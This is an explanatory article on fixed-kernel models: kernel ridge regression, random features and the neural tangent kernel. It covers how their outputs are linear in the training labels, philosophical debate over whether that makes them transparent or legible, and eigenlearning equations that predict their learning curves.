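# Predictability and human legibility of fixed-kernel models

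## What is a fixed-kernel model, and why are its outputs linear in the training labels?

A fixed-kernel model is a machine-learning model that uses a function set before training to turn each input into a list of numbers, called features. Its output is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts only the weights. Classical kernel methods from statistics have this form, as do some very wide neural networks in a mathematical limit that theorists described in 2018 and 2019.

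When a fixed-kernel model is trained to minimise squared error, a short formula gives its output for any input as a weighted sum of the training labels (the right answers supplied with the training examples). People disagree about whether this makes the models understandable. A model is predictable if someone can calculate in advance what it will output, how often it will err, or how far its output can move. It is legible if a person can follow why it gives its output, using concepts they already have. A weighted sum over a million random numbers might well be predictable without being legible, so the disagreement depends largely on what the formula contains and when it holds.

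### Feature maps, kernels and random features

Suppose we want to predict the price of a rectangular plot of land from its length l and width w, and that price is proportional to area. A weighted sum of l and w can't represent this, but a weighted sum of l, w and their product lw can. The function that maps (l, w) to (l, w, lw) is called a feature map, usually written φ. The rule a·l + b·w + c·lw is linear in these features but not in l and w, because doubling both l and w quadruples lw.

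A kernel scores how similar two inputs are. It multiplies their feature lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which is called taking the inner product: k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). For the plots, this gives ll′ + ww′ + ll′ww′. A computer can often evaluate the kernel without writing out the features. For example, the Gaussian kernel has an infinitely long feature list, but its value can be computed directly from the formula exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

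Features need not mean anything to a person. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) starts from a kernel and generates a finite list of features whose inner products approximate it. For the Gaussian kernel, the method draws a random direction ω from a bell curve and records two features of the input, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). For two inputs x and x′, multiplying the matching features and adding the products gives cos(ω·(x − x′)), and the average of this over all directions is exactly the Gaussian kernel. A computer approximates that average using D random directions. For any given pair, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), so with 1,000 directions an error of 0.1 or more has a probability of at most about 1.3 per cent. The term random features means that the directions are drawn at random and then left fixed, while training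 fits only the weights on the features.

The number of such features needed varies widely between tasks. On a classification dataset of 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht used 500 random directions and got an error of 14.9 per cent after nine seconds of computing, compared with 15.1 per cent after seven minutes for an exact kernel method. On a dataset of 522,000 examples, the error was 11.6 per cent even with 5,000 directions, while the exact method reached 2.2 per cent. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Feature Maps for Shift-Invariant Kernels* (2014) reports that earlier researchers had needed over 200,000 random features to match the deep networks of the time on TIMIT, a standard speech recognition dataset.

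### The formula and its label weights

Let Φ be the table whose rows are the feature lists of the n training inputs, and let y be the column of their labels. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

‖Φw − y‖² + δ‖w‖².

The first term is the total squared error on the training examples. The second penalises large weights, and the number δ, called the ridge, sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives Φᵀ(Φw − y) + δw = 0. For δ above zero this rearranges to w = Φᵀa, with a = (y − Φw)/δ. The best weights are therefore a sum of the training examples' feature lists, each multiplied by its coefficient in a.

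Putting w = Φᵀa back into the definition of a gives δa = y − Ka. Here K = ΦΦᵀ is the table of kernel scores between all pairs of training inputs. Solving for a gives (K + δI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix and the exponent −1 marks the inverse, which undoes multiplication by a matrix as division undoes multiplication by a number. The prediction for a new input x is φ(x)·w, and so

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y,

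where k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each training input. This is kernel ridge regression. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, start from the same formula and describe it as two implicit steps, a mapping of the data to nonlinear features and then a linear fit. The ridge may also shrink to zero if K has an inverse. The rule then reproduces every training label exactly, and has the smallest weights of all the linear rules on those features that do so.

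Everything to the left of y in the formula is a row of n numbers, one for each training example, called the label weights for the input x. They depend only on x, the training inputs, the kernel and the ridge, so a computer could calculate them before anyone had labelled the data.

An example with two training points shows this linearity. Each point has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, so K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The new input has similarities k = (0.8, 0.6) to the two points, and δ = 0. The inverse of K is [[1.333, −0.667], [−0.667, 1.333]], and multiplying k by it gives label weights of 0.667 and 0.267. With labels (1, −1), the prediction is 0.667 − 0.267 = 0.4. If the second label is corrected to 1, the prediction becomes 0.667 + 0.267 ≈ 0.933. The prediction rises by the change in the label times its weight, 2 × 0.267, so the effect of the correction can be calculated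 without retraining.

The second example's weight is much smaller than its similarity of 0.6 because it resembles the first example and largely repeats its contribution. Label weights are similarities corrected for this kind of overlap, and with other numbers some of them are negative. They also depend on which inputs are in the training set. Without the second example, the first would have a label weight of 0.8. A ridge shrinks the weights. With δ = 0.5, they fall to 0.45 and 0.25, and the prediction for labels (1, −1) halves to 0.2.

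### One rule, written two ways

The derivation gave two expressions for the same prediction. One is a sum over features, f(x) = w·φ(x). The other is a sum over training examples, f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x), where the coefficients aᵢ come from multiplying the labels by the inverse matrix. Multiplying the similarities k(xᵢ, x) by that matrix instead gives the same prediction as a weighted sum of the labels.

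The similarities in the example can be produced by the feature lists φ(x₁) = (1, 0, 0), φ(x₂) = (0.5, 0.866, 0) and φ(x) = (0.8, 0.231, 0.554). For labels (1, −1), the coefficients a are 2 and −2, so the sum over training examples is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The feature weights are twice the first list minus twice the second, or (1, −1.732, 0), so the sum over features is 0.8 − 1.732 × 0.231, which is also 0.4. The third feature has weight zero because its value is zero in both training examples.

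The sum over examples requires keeping the training data and comparing each new input with all of it, while the sum over features requires only the weights and the recipe for the features. Rahimi and Recht wanted this reduction in storage and computation. The choice of form also determines whether a person trying to understand the model looks at a list of features with their weights or a list of training examples with theirs.

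### How a wide neural network reaches the same form

A neural network's output depends on its parameters through several layers of nonlinear functions, and training changes every layer, so the network does not look like a fixed-kernel model. The two are connected because a smooth curve is nearly the same as its tangent line close to the point where they touch.

Let θ stand for all the parameters of the network, θ₀ for their random starting values, and f₀(x) for the output of the untrained network. The linearisation at the starting weights is

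f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

For each parameter, the gradient ∇f₀(x) contains the rate at which the output for x changes when that parameter changes. The gradient acts as a feature map, so a network with ten million parameters has ten million features for each input. The network computes these features from its random initial weights, and training does not change them. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that this makes the linearised network a kind of random features method.

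Every feature map has its kernel. The one for gradients is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced: Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). It governs how training on one example spills over to other inputs. Under gradient descent in very small steps with squared loss, the output for x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

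where η is the learning rate. Each remaining training error pushes on the output for x in proportion to the similarity between x and that example. The equation holds for a network of any size, but in general nobody can solve it on paper, because the gradients change as the parameters move and Θ changes with them.

Jacot and colleagues proved that this drift disappears in fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one layer after another. In that limit, the NTK at the start of training depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, not on their random draw. It then stays constant throughout training because each parameter moves by a vanishing amount, although the combined movement of so many parameters still changes the output. The internal activations hardly change either, so infinitely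 wide networks of this kind learn no new features. Jacot and colleagues also trained two networks for 200 steps, and the kernel visibly grew in the one with layers 500 neurons wide but stayed almost fixed in the one with layers 10,000 neurons wide.

Lee and colleagues proved a rate for this convergence. Their theorem covers squared loss, hidden layers of equal width n and inputs of length at most 1. It also requires the NTK matrix of the training inputs to be invertible and the learning rate to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Under these conditions, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ throughout training by at most a constant divided by √n, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Making the network a hundred times wider therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. The constant depends on the depth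 and the training set, and experiments are needed to show how closely networks of ordinary size follow the limit.

With Θ constant, the equation for df(x)/dt has an exact solution. After long training it reads

f(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹f₀(X)],

where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel scores between training inputs. The first term is kernel ridge regression with the NTK as its kernel and a ridge of zero. The bracket is what remains of the network's random initial output.

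### Lazy training is a matter of scale

When a network stays close to its linearisation during training, researchers say it is in the kernel regime, or lazy regime. Making a network wider is one way to reach this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the underlying cause is the scale of the model's output, and that almost any smooth model can train lazily if its output starts near zero.

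A model with a single parameter w shows why scaling up the output keeps the tangent kernel nearly fixed. Let the output be α(w² − 1), where α is the scale factor, and start at w = 1, where the output is 0. To reach a target of 1, training must bring w² to 1 + 1/α. The gradient of the output is 2αw, and the tangent kernel is its square, 4α²w², so the kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. It doubles when α = 1 but grows by only one per cent when α = 100, because with a larger α the model reaches the target with a smaller change in w.

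For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy when

‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) is the output at the starting weights and y* is the target, while Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. In words, the distance to travel times the curvature has to be small beside the square of the slope. In the one-parameter model the expression equals 1/(2α). The criterion is sufficient and not necessary, so a model can fail it and still train lazily.

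Whether a wide network is a fixed-kernel model depends on how its output is scaled as well as on its width. In a two-layer network of m neurons, the output is a sum over neurons times a scaling factor. With a factor of 1/√m, and a random start whose contributions average out to zero, the network becomes lazy as m grows, meaning that its kernel barely changes during training. With a factor of 1/m, it approaches a different limit, called the mean-field limit, in which the neurons' weights keep changing during training and the kernel changes too.

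### When linearity in the labels holds

Whether the output is linear in the labels depends on the loss function as well as on the kernel being constant. For squared loss, the pull of each training example is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is linear in both the output and the label, and this allowed the exact solution. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, replaces it with σ(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ, where σ is a nonlinear function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A wide network can stay in the kernel regime under this loss, but Lee and colleagues found no closed form for its outputs and had to solve the equations numerically.

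When a model is trained on a single example with squared loss and no ridge, labels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give fitted outputs of exactly 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With cross-entropy, the same labels give outputs of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, which do not lie on a straight line when plotted against the labels. If the label is 1, the output under cross-entropy grows for as long as training continues.

Hinge loss, the loss of the support vector machine, breaks linearity in another way. For labels of 1 and −1 it equals max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so an example that the fitted model classifies with enough margin gets a coefficient of zero. The set of such examples depends on the labels. Correcting one label can therefore change the coefficients of all the others, and there are no fixed label weights to compute in advance.

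Even with squared loss, the bracketed term with the initial output remains. It contains no labels, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant for each input. In the two-example case, if the untrained network gave 0.3 and −0.1 on the training inputs and 0.2 on the new one, the extra term would be 0.2 − (0.667 × 0.3 − 0.267 × 0.1) = 0.027. Labels (1, −1) would then lead to 0.427 and labels (1, 1) to 0.960, which still differ by 0.533. The term therefore doesn't change the effect of changing a label, but it does make the prediction depend on the random start. In the infinite-width limit the term has a mean of zero, so averaging over many random starts removes it. Chizat and colleagues also used a symmetrised start, in which each neuron is paired with a copy that has the opposite output sign, so that the untrained network outputs zero everywhere.

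Linearity also requires that the label weights not depend on the labels indirectly. Stopping the training early preserves linearity if the stopping time is set beforehand. At ηt = 1, the label weights in the example are 0.441 and 0.284 instead of 0.667 and 0.267, but they still don't depend on the labels. If an engineer instead picks the stopping time, the ridge or the kernel by checking which choice fits the labels best, the weights depend on the labels through that choice. They also depend on the labels when someone uses the empirical NTK, the tangent kernel computed from one actual finite network, and computes it after training. The network's features have by then adapted to the labels, at least a little, so the kernel itself depends on y even though the formula for f(x) still looks linear in y.

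Linearity in the labels does not imply linearity in the inputs. The gradients of a network and the Gaussian kernel are both nonlinear functions of x, so doubling every pixel value of an image does not double the output. The training inputs also affect the output nonlinearly, because they enter through the inverse of K, and changing one of them changes the weights on all the labels.

To classify with squared loss, Lee and colleagues labeled one class 1 and the other −1, and trained the network to output those numbers. The natural decision rule takes the sign of the output, which applies a threshold to the linear formula's result. In the two-example case, correcting the second label from −1 to 1 moves the output from 0.4 to 0.933 and doesn't change the decision. Correcting only the first label, from 1 to −1, moves the output from 0.4 to −0.933 and reverses the decision.

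## What can "transparent" mean, and which meanings fit a fixed-kernel model?

The formula for kernel ridge regression lets a computer work out how much each training label contributes to each prediction. Whether this makes a model transparent depends on what we want the word to mean. The case for calling a fixed-kernel model transparent has four premises:

1. The output is a linear rule over features that training does not change.
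2. With squared loss, training has a single solution, and a closed formula gives it.
3. From this formula, anyone with a computer can calculate what each training label contributes to each prediction.
4. A model is transparent if people can calculate its solution and the contribution of each label.

It follows that a fixed-kernel model trained with squared loss is transparent. The case against starts from a different definition:

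1. A model is transparent only if a person can follow why it gives its outputs, in concepts the person already has.
2. A fixed-kernel model may use millions of features, each a random mixture of the inputs that matches no such concept.
3. Calculating a weighted sum of these features does not show the person what any of them means.

On this view, people can calculate the model's outputs but the model is still not transparent.

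The two arguments differ in how they define transparency. An opponent can accept all the mathematics in the case for transparency and reject only premise 4, that the ability to calculate is sufficient for transparency.

Training has a single solution when the ridge δ is above zero, because the penalised error then curves upwards by at least 2δ in every direction and so has one lowest point. With no ridge and more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the labels perfectly, and the formula gives only the one with the smallest norm. The solution also depends on the draw of the random features. A second draw gives different features and weights, even if the predictions barely change.

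### A model with a million features

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides transparency into simulatability (of the whole model), decomposability (of its parts) and algorithmic transparency (of its training procedure). A model that decides whether a 28 × 28 pixel image shows the digit 3 can illustrate how these apply. It computes a cosine and a sine for each of 500,000 random directions, which gives a million features. Its weights come from ridge regression on 10,000 labelled images.

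A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. In the digit model, each random direction requires 784 multiplications, one per pixel. At one multiplication a second, a person needs 13 minutes for a single direction and more than 12 years for all of them. Multiplying the million features by their weights takes another 11 days. Writing the model as a sum over training examples, with the exact Gaussian kernel in place of random features, cuts the total to about three months. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits restrict the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude.

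Some large models are still quick to work through. Lipton points out that a decision tree can have many nodes while each prediction follows one short path from root to leaf. In the digit model, each prediction uses practically all of the million terms, because the cosines and sines are almost never exactly zero and ridge regression rarely sets a weight to exactly zero.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The digit model's inputs are pixels and its last calculation is a sum, both of which are easy to understand. But a feature such as cos(ω·x) mixes all 784 pixels in random proportions and takes the cosine of the result. Its weight measures how strongly the label is associated with the feature, but the feature has no intuitive meaning. Lipton says that decomposability rules out some models with highly engineered or anonymous features,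 and random features are highly anonymous.

Weights can mislead even when the features have names. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features are in the model. The digit model has a million features but only 10,000 training images, so the features must largely duplicate one another on those images. With a small ridge penalty, adding an exact copy of a feature roughly halves its weight and hardly changes the predictions. The importance of a random feature therefore can't be judged from the size of its weight alone.

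The digit model does have algorithmic transparency. Lipton's example is the linear model, for which we know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. This is useful to an engineer whose system retrains every night, although it doesn't guarantee good predictions. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked such guarantees. Jacot and colleagues and Lee and colleagues later proved them for some very wide networks, so algorithmic transparency is the one of Lipton's three properties that a neural network gains by entering the kernel regime.

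Transparency of the training algorithm may not be the kind most people want. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) reports that requests for interpretability tend to come from outside the machine learning community, and that end-users more often want to understand the model than the algorithm that trained it. This is one writer's experience, not a survey, but it fits the objection to premise 4.

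### A spam filter with readable features

The objection so far depends on the features being random, which suggests that a linear rule over meaningful features would be easy to read. Jenna Burrell tested this idea on a spam filter in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email that appear on a fixed list, and marks the email as spam if the total is high enough. It is a support vector machine, so it has no fixed label weights, but its rule is linear in the features and every feature is a word.

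Suppose the filter gives "dollar" a weight of 0.3, "please" 0.2 and "meeting" −0.4, and marks any total above zero as spam. An email with all three words scores 0.1, so it is marked as spam. Anyone can check this sum and see that the email would have passed without "please". Explaining why "please" should count towards spam is much harder, because its weight depends on which other words are on the list and how often the words occurred together in the training emails.

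Burrell observes that people recognise spam by its genre, such as the stranger who needs help moving a fortune abroad or the sales pitch for pills. The filter ignores word order and has no feature for the story an email tells. She traces this kind of opacity to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and "human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation" (quoted in Creel, 2020, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*).

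A person who sees a large weight on "dollar" still learns something true about the filter and can guess what happens when the word disappears. Experiments are needed to tell whether seeing such weights improves people's judgements. But Burrell's example shows that named features and a linear rule are not enough to make a model legible when the reasons people would recognise are spread over many small weights. The digit model has the same problem, and its features don't have names.

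### Linear in the features but not in the pixels

Lipton disputes the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He accepts it for algorithmic transparency, but argues that a linear model with very many features loses simulatability, and that a compact neural network may be easier to work through. A linear model with heavily engineered features loses decomposability, and it often needs such features to be as accurate as a deep network, which can work directly on raw or lightly processed data. In his own work on clinical records, linear models came close to recurrent neural networks only by giving up decomposability. He adds that deep networks learn internal representations that people can visualise or cluster afterwards.

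This argument shows that neither kind of model is better on every count. It is weaker support for the claim that deep networks are decomposable, because Lipton's definition also covers parameters and calculations, and a network with readable inputs may have millions of unreadable parameters. Random features change the comparison, because they are drawn at random and don't reflect an engineer's intent as hand-engineered features do. The digit model loses both simulatability and decomposability, and it has no learned representations to inspect instead.

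Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, treats linear models as a paradigm of interpretability and names four properties that make them so. The graph of a linear model is a flat surface. Each parameter gives how strongly one input affects the output. The contributions of the inputs add up, without interactions. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. Räz agrees with Lipton that high dimension makes linear models harder to grasp, but replies that this is true of every kind of model and that interpretability comes in degrees.

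Räz's account concerns understanding the function from inputs to outputs. The digit model has all four properties as a function of its features but none as a function of its pixels. In the feature cos(x₁ + x₂), for example, the effect of the input x₁ depends on the input x₂. Increasing x₁ from 0 to π/2 lowers the feature from 1 to 0 if x₂ is 0, but raises it from −1 to 0 if x₂ is π. In a random feature of an image, the effect of each of the 784 pixels depends on the others in the same way.

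Räz concludes that a model becomes harder to interpret as it has more inputs, more parameters, stronger nonlinearity in single inputs and more complex interactions between inputs. He places deep networks at the difficult end of all four scales. The digit model belongs there too, although its rule is linear in its features. Räz sets aside Lipton's worry about engineered features because he sees it as being about how the model relates to the world. This is reasonable when the features have agreed meanings, but random features make the function itself hard to read.

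The digit model has all four of Räz's properties when we treat its output as a function of the training labels. For a fixed image, the output is linear in the labels, though there are 10,000 of them, and each has a plain meaning, "3" or "not 3". A fixed-kernel model is therefore a linear model in Räz's demanding sense if we want to explain how its training labels shaped an output, but not if we want to explain what in the image led to it.

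### Opacity relative to a person

A model may also be opaque to one person and clear to another. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" to describe both a system and the position of someone trying to know about it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined it in the second sense in 2009. As Creel reports his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it.

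Under this definition, whether the digit model is transparent depends on which elements matter. An engineer who wants to know how training works needs the kernel, the ridge and the data, and can know how each enters the formula. Someone who wants to know why one image scored 0.7 may need the million weights, which nobody holds in mind. Humphreys also suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine every step. A person could examine each step of the digit model this way, because the steps are only multiplications, cosines, sines and additions.

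Creel replies that almost any program meets this standard in principle, since one can trace its execution, but that tracing a long program might take more than a lifetime. Even a complete trace might not reveal how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Individual contributions are easier to determine in the digit model than in a deep network. Each of the digit model's features contributes exactly its value times its weight, and the contributions add up, though the features are unnamed. The contribution of a neuron in an early layer of a deep network is not this simple, because later layers transform what it passes on.

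Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. She notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the algorithm it learns, and that functional transparency can apply to either.

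The learning algorithm of a fixed-kernel model is functionally transparent, since it is ridge regression. The learned rule is harder to classify. We know its general form, but Creel distinguishes knowing an algorithm's class from knowing the algorithm itself. She also holds that deep networks lack functional transparency when we can trace every neuron but still can't say how the learned rule produces a classification. By that standard, the digit model lacks it too.

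Structural transparency is easier to achieve. A programmer can write the digit model in a few lines and explain what each line does. Creel warns, however, that we learn little from a map of the parts when they are tiny, simple and numerous, as they are in a deep network. Run transparency requires a record of both the random draw and the training data, because both affect the weights.

The closed formula also helps detect errors, which is one of Creel's main reasons for wanting transparency. She describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two software packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. The digit model allows a similar check without a second package or any knowledge of what the features mean. An engineer can find the weights by gradient descent, calculate the same predictions from the formula, and look for a mistake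 if the two sets of predictions differ.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

Heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure, because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. Physicists can see this without solving any equations. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) made this ability their criterion of intelligibility: a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Räz applies the criterion to trained models.

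The theory of fixed-kernel models meets this criterion well. Someone who knows it can see that a larger ridge pulls the predictions towards zero, or that two identical training images will share the weight that one of them would have had alone. With a Gaussian kernel, they can also see that the prediction for an input far from all the training images will be close to zero, because the input's similarity to each of them is close to zero.

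A particular trained model meets the criterion less well than the theory does. If a new image nearly matches a training image, and other similar images have the same label, a theorist can guess the output. But if the image resembles some 3s and some 8s, the output depends on thousands of similarities and the overlaps between them, so the theorist has to run the calculation. The criterion therefore supports calling the theory intelligible, but not each model the theory covers.

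### Is mathematical understanding enough?

A defender of premise 4 can reply that mathematical understanding is also human understanding. Mathematicians have concepts such as similarity, eigenvalue and convexity that they can use to understand why a fixed-kernel model behaves as it does. Similarly, some people understand planetary motion even though most can't solve the equations. Legibility requires concepts that the reader already has, and a trained reader has more of them.

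Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives some support to this reply, though he is writing about machine learning in general. He counts mathematical answers to general questions, such as why training finds good solutions, as explanations. He also argues that a scientific community settles whether people can grasp an explanation, so a formula doesn't fail merely because a layperson can't follow it. He cautions that theorems about simplified networks may show only how real networks could work. This caution doesn't apply to a model that really has a fixed kernel, because the formula describes the model itself and not a simplified version of it.

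The reply works for questions about training. A theorist who explains why the digit model, given its ridge, reaches the same solution from any starting weights has understood something about the model, and "transparent" is a fair word for that. The reply is weaker when someone asks why the model gave a particular image its score. Räz observes that one could answer by citing the output's whole history, including the model, the training process and the data, but that this would be too large to grasp and so would not be an explanation.

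For one image, the formula produces 10,000 label weights, each depending on all the training images through the inverse of the kernel matrix. Mathematical training helps a person understand where these weights come from, but it doesn't help them much in taking in all 10,000. A theorist would have to look for a shorter explanation, such as a few training images that have most of the total weight, and the formula doesn't guarantee that one exists.

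## What can be predicted about a fixed-kernel model before it is tested?

One might want to predict a fixed-kernel model's output on a single input, its average error over many inputs, or its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. With squared loss, the formula k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y gives the output on a single input x exactly. But evaluating the formula amounts to running the model, because the model computes its outputs the same way.

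A prediction would be more useful if it took less work than running the model, or didn't require the input. An engineer deciding whether to pay for 100,000 labelled images instead of 10,000 wants to know how much the extra images would reduce the error. Theorists have equations for predicting this, which start from the patterns that a kernel model learns most easily.

### Eigenfunctions and the budget of n examples

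A function φ is an eigenfunction of a kernel k if averaging k(x, x′)φ(x′) over all inputs x′ in the data distribution gives λφ(x), a rescaled copy of φ. The number λ is the eigenvalue. We can choose the eigenfunctions so that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different ones has an average of 0. A target function that the kernel can express is then a sum v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …, and the squared coefficients vᵢ² add up to the target's average square, called its power.

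Suppose there are only two inputs, which are equally common, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. One eigenfunction has the value 1 on both inputs, and its eigenvalue is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The other has the values 1 and −1, and its eigenvalue is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. If we train on the first input alone, with the label 1 and no ridge, the model outputs 1 on that input and 0.5 on the other. The 0.5 is a better guess if the two labels agree than if they differ.

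Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) measure this in *The Eigenlearning Framework* with a quantity they call learnability. They train the model with an eigenfunction as the target, then average the target times the prediction over all inputs. In the two-input case, the learnability of the constant pattern is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and that of the opposite-sign pattern is (1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The two learnabilities add up to 1, the number of training examples.

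Simon and colleagues proved that, with no ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal patterns add up to exactly n, and with a ridge they add up to less. Raising one eigenvalue can only help the model learn that eigenfunction and can only hurt its learning of the others. No kernel is therefore good for every target, so an engineer has to choose one whose large eigenvalues belong to patterns that matter for the task. In an experiment with ten points on a circle, the learnabilities summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

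### The equations for average error

For larger problems, the learnability of eigenfunction i is approximately

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the positive number that satisfies

ΣLᵢ + δ/κ = n.

The number κ works as a soft threshold. The model has largely learned the patterns with eigenvalues far above κ and has hardly begun to learn those far below it. More training examples lower the threshold. The average squared error on new examples is then

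error = [n/(n − ΣLᵢ²)] × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²],

where ε² is the variance of the noise in the labels, including the test labels. The second bracket contains the part of the target that the model misses on average, plus the noise. The first is the overfitting coefficient, which accounts for the accidents of a particular training set.

Suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions, all with an eigenvalue of 1, and the target has a total power of 1. With 50 training examples, no ridge and no noise, the condition on κ becomes 100/(1 + κ) = 50, so κ = 1 and every learnability is 0.5. The overfitting coefficient is 50/(50 − 25) = 2, and the missed part of the target has a power of 0.25, so the error is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A model that always output zero would have an error of 1.

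If we raise ten of the eigenvalues to 100, κ becomes about 1.24. The learnability of those ten patterns rises to 0.99, while that of the other 90 falls to 0.45. The error is now about 0.0003 if the target consists only of the ten favoured patterns, but about 0.69 if it consists only of the others. The same kernel and 50 examples can therefore give a nearly perfect model or a poor one, and we can calculate which if we know the target's coefficients.

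The equations also predict that more data can increase the error. With 100 equal eigenvalues and a noise variance of 0.1, the error is 0.7 at 50 examples and about 10 at 99, where the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly and the overfitting coefficient reaches 100. An engineer who knew only that the model fitted its training data perfectly could not predict this increase. A ridge of 10 reduces the error at 99 examples to about 0.37.

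The conservation law is exact, but the equations for individual learnabilities and for the error are approximate. In the two-input case, they give learnabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, although the sum is still right. Simon and colleagues derived the equations by treating the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables, which is not rigorous. Karkada and colleagues note that the equations become exact only in a limit where the number of examples and the number of eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues grow together. They add that no realistic problem meets these conditions, but that experiments have found the approximation error to be small even with modest training sets.

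### Predicting learning curves from the data's covariance

To use these equations, we need the eigenvalues, the eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients. Earlier researchers got them by building a large kernel matrix and decomposing it numerically, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't show what the eigenfunctions look like. Karkada and colleagues instead proposed a formula called the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution).

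The guess applies to rotation-invariant kernels, whose score depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. The Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network are both examples. The formula starts from the covariance matrix, which records how pixels vary together across images. This matrix gives the mixtures of pixels along which the images vary most, called principal directions, and the variances γ₁, γ₂, … along them. Let z₁, z₂, … be an image's coordinates along these directions, rescaled to variance 1.

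According to the ansatz, the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of a product is a constant c, which depends on the kernel and the total degree, times one factor of γᵢ for each power of zᵢ.

Suppose two directions, z₁ and z₂, have variances of 0.5 and 0.1, and the kernel is a Gaussian of width 2, for which each extra degree divides c by 4. Relative to the constant function, the eigenvalue is 0.125 for z₁, 0.025 for z₂, 0.0156 for the quadratic in z₁, 0.0020 for the cubic in z₁ and 0.0006 for the quadratic in z₂. A kernel model therefore needs fewer examples to learn a cubic pattern along the main direction than a quadratic one along the minor direction.

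When the data follow a bell curve and the kernel is wide, the kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials. For a single input x with a variance of 1, the kernel's features are approximately 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, where σ is the kernel's width, and each feature is much smaller than the one before. The first feature gives the constant eigenfunction and the second gives x. The third feature overlaps with the constant, and removing that overlap gives the eigenfunction x² − 1, up to scale.

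Karkada and colleagues proved the ansatz for Gaussian data in two limits, one where a Gaussian kernel becomes very wide and one where the constants c of a kernel that depends only on the inner product fall very quickly with degree. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro later showed in *Learning between the peaks* (2026) that the eigenvalue formula becomes exact for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data as the number of dimensions grows, as long as the variance is not concentrated in a few directions. For real images, the ansatz remains an empirical claim.

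To test it, Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves, which plot test error against the number of training examples. They used CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet-32 (small versions of the ImageNet photographs). The targets included single polynomials and real distinctions, such as vehicles versus animals. The researchers ran kernel regression up to 50 times per setting, with 5,000 new test images each time. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. On ImageNet-32, they also predicted how many examples the model would need to reduce the error on various polynomials to 0.5.

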